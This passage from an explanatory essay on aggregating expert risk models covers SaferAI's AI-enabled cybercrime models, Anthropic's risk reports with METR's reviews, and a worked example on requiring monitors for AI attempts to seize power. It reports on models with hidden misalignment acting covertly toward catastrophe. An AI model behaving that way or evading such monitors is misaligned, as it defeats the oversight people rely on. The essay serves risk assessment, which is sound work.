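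This approach requires both forecasters to say in advance how each answer would affect their estimates, which may be hard for someone who simply distrusts long arguments. Neither forecaster has to accept the other's model.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

Quantitative risk modelling is routine in some industries outside AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, review its use in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They find that AI companies and researchers mostly measure what AI systems can do, which is a source of risk but not the risk itself. They also find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.

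SaferAI, the organisation behind that review, tried to do better for cybercrime in December 2025, when it published nine models of attacks that criminals or governments might carry out with AI's help, from amateur phishing to state espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It splits the chance of success into steps that must all succeed, such as gaining access to a network and then moving through it.

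The experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability. The ability levels come from two sets of hacking tasks that researchers use to test AI. An expert would typically be asked how likely a step is to succeed if the attackers' AI can solve a certain task and all the easier ones.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom SaferAI approached did this for one of the models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small companies. The model has ten factors with five tasks each, so it required 50 estimates. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers with the help of experienced forecasters and answered again. For the other models, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) simulated five experts, and one human expert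 checked the results for implausible figures.

The program combines the nine experts' answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's estimates, and calculating the damage. It repeats this many times, with each expert equally likely to be picked. The result is a linear pool, which is a mixture of the nine complete models. In the six-stage example, this method would give 27% rather than 4.7%.

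The main advantage is that the program never combines one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the defences. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 10% success rate, and another expects 1,000 with a 50% success rate. They predict 10 and 500 successful attacks, which average 255. Averaging each factor first would give 550 attacks with a 30% success rate, or 165 successes. This ignores that the same expert is pessimistic about both factors.

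This has the usual drawback of a linear pool. Even if both experts think the number of attacks is independent of the success rate, the two are related in the mixture. An expert on criminal gangs and an expert on network security also get the same weights for every factor, regardless of its subject.

The method also can't represent disagreement about structure, because SaferAI fixed the structure in advance. Its staff chose the scenarios and steps with advice from cybersecurity specialists, and the nine experts then filled in numbers. An expert who thought attackers could skip a step couldn't remove it, although she could give it a high probability. The network is also too simple for some questions. Murray and colleagues note that one can't use it to calculate the chance of success at one step given success at another.

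Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain several of these choices. They considered credal networks but judged that the calculations could be too demanding, and they left out copulas for simplicity. They also don't model any link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, though they expect easier attacks to attract more people. To check their review process, they gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and shows only that he could spot deliberately falsified figures.

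Seven of the nine models gave a higher risk with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The size of the increase is very uncertain. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact figures for decisions. They intend the method to work for loss of control over AI as well, but have tested it mainly on cybercrime, where records of past attacks provide a starting point.

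### Agreeing that the risk is low

AI companies now publish assessments of the danger from their own systems. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes.

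METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the new assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

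Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, is also about capabilities. Most of the others concern the models' motives and the company's defences. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It expects little harm from known misalignment or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from either. It is less sure that they would stop a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment. Both METR and Anthropic rely on limited capabilities, but METR gives the other reasons much less weight.

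That matters because capabilities are growing. The following figures are invented, and neither organisation has published a breakdown like this. The first account relies almost entirely on limited capabilities, and the second relies on motives and safeguards as well:

| | Models capable of causing a catastrophe | Misaligned, if capable | Safeguards fail, if misaligned | Risk now | Risk once models are capable |
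|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 25% |
| Second account | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Averaged stages | 0.11 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 1.2% | 11% |
| Average of final answers | – | – | – | 0.5% | 14% |

The two accounts give exactly the same risk today but differ by a factor of ten once the models are capable enough. Averaging their final answers preserves today's agreement but hides what it depends on. Averaging each stage separately more than doubles the estimate of today's risk, although neither account supports the higher figure. Like the citizens who wanted a bridge, the two sides agree for incompatible reasons, so an outsider has less reason to trust their shared conclusion than the agreement suggests.

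The last column assumes that the models become capable through further development, as both accounts predict. If testers instead discovered that *today's* models were already capable, that would be strong evidence for the second account, which gave this a probability of 0.20, compared with only 0.02 in the first. The averaged risk would then rise to 4.5% instead of 14%. A group that pools only the final probabilities can't distinguish these two cases.

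METR's agreement is also not an independent finding, because Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Any mistake in the company's evidence could mislead both Anthropic and METR. The review adds a judgment of how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

METR had far more access to unpublished data for another part of the assessment, which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Here too, the two sides agreed about catastrophe but could still disagree about an event on the way to it. Asking only for the probability of catastrophe would not have revealed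 this.

### Does a safeguard reduce the risk?

Suppose a government is considering whether to require AI companies to monitor their own systems for attempts to seize power. It consults three experts, whose models resemble the ones at the start of this section. The first uses a chain of stages and thinks that monitoring would halve the chance of one of them. The second thinks there are three separate routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.4, and that monitoring would halve only one. The third relies on the record of past predictions and sees no reason to think that monitoring would make a difference:

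| | Risk without monitoring | Risk with monitoring | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of stages | 10% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Separate routes | 78.4% | 71.2% | 7.2 |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Equal-weight average | 29.5% | 25.4% | 4.1 |

The experts disagree greatly about the risk but much less about the safeguard, which none of them thinks would do harm. If it costs little, the government can require it without deciding which expert is right or relying on the average of 29.5%. The second expert is the most worried but thinks monitoring removes less than a tenth of the danger, so she would probably want something that works on all three routes.

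Now suppose the first expert revises her model because monitoring might reassure companies, leading them to deploy a risky system 90% of the time instead of 40%. In her model, monitoring now raises the risk from 10% to 11.25%, because the extra deployments outweigh its benefit. The average of the experts' estimates still falls by 2.0 percentage points, which hides the fact that one of them now expects the policy to increase the risk.

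Another method is to have the experts vote on each arrow. The arrow from monitoring to deployment would then lose by two votes to one, perhaps only because the other two experts had never thought about it, and the group's model would show no danger. To pool probabilities on the first expert's graph, the government would have to ask the other two to fill in tables for stages that aren't in their models. If it keeps the models separate, it gets effects ranging from a 7.2-point reduction to a 1.25-point increase. It can also see that the disagreement about whether the policy helps depends on how companies behave once they have a monitoring system. It can investigate that behavior and perhaps regulate it by setting separate conditions for deployment.

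The government may still have to decide before it knows which model is right. It can then use model averaging, weighting each model's predicted effects by its confidence in that model, and report the separate results beside the average.

SaferAI's models are meant to help with such choices by showing which step of an attack a defence should target. If every step is necessary, halving the chance of any one step halves the number of successful attacks. But the models leave out the link between success and the number of attackers, so they could omit a further benefit if criminals gave up, just as a simple chain omits the harm if companies relax.

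For AI, this sort of analysis is still mostly a proposal. In aviation, according to Murray and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety frameworks typically set thresholds for what a model can do instead, and attach safeguards to them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies to model systemic risks, and written arguments and outside criticism are already in use, as in Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews. Neither those reviews nor SaferAI's networks combine causal models with different structures, and MTAIR's weighted average combines only the models' final answers.
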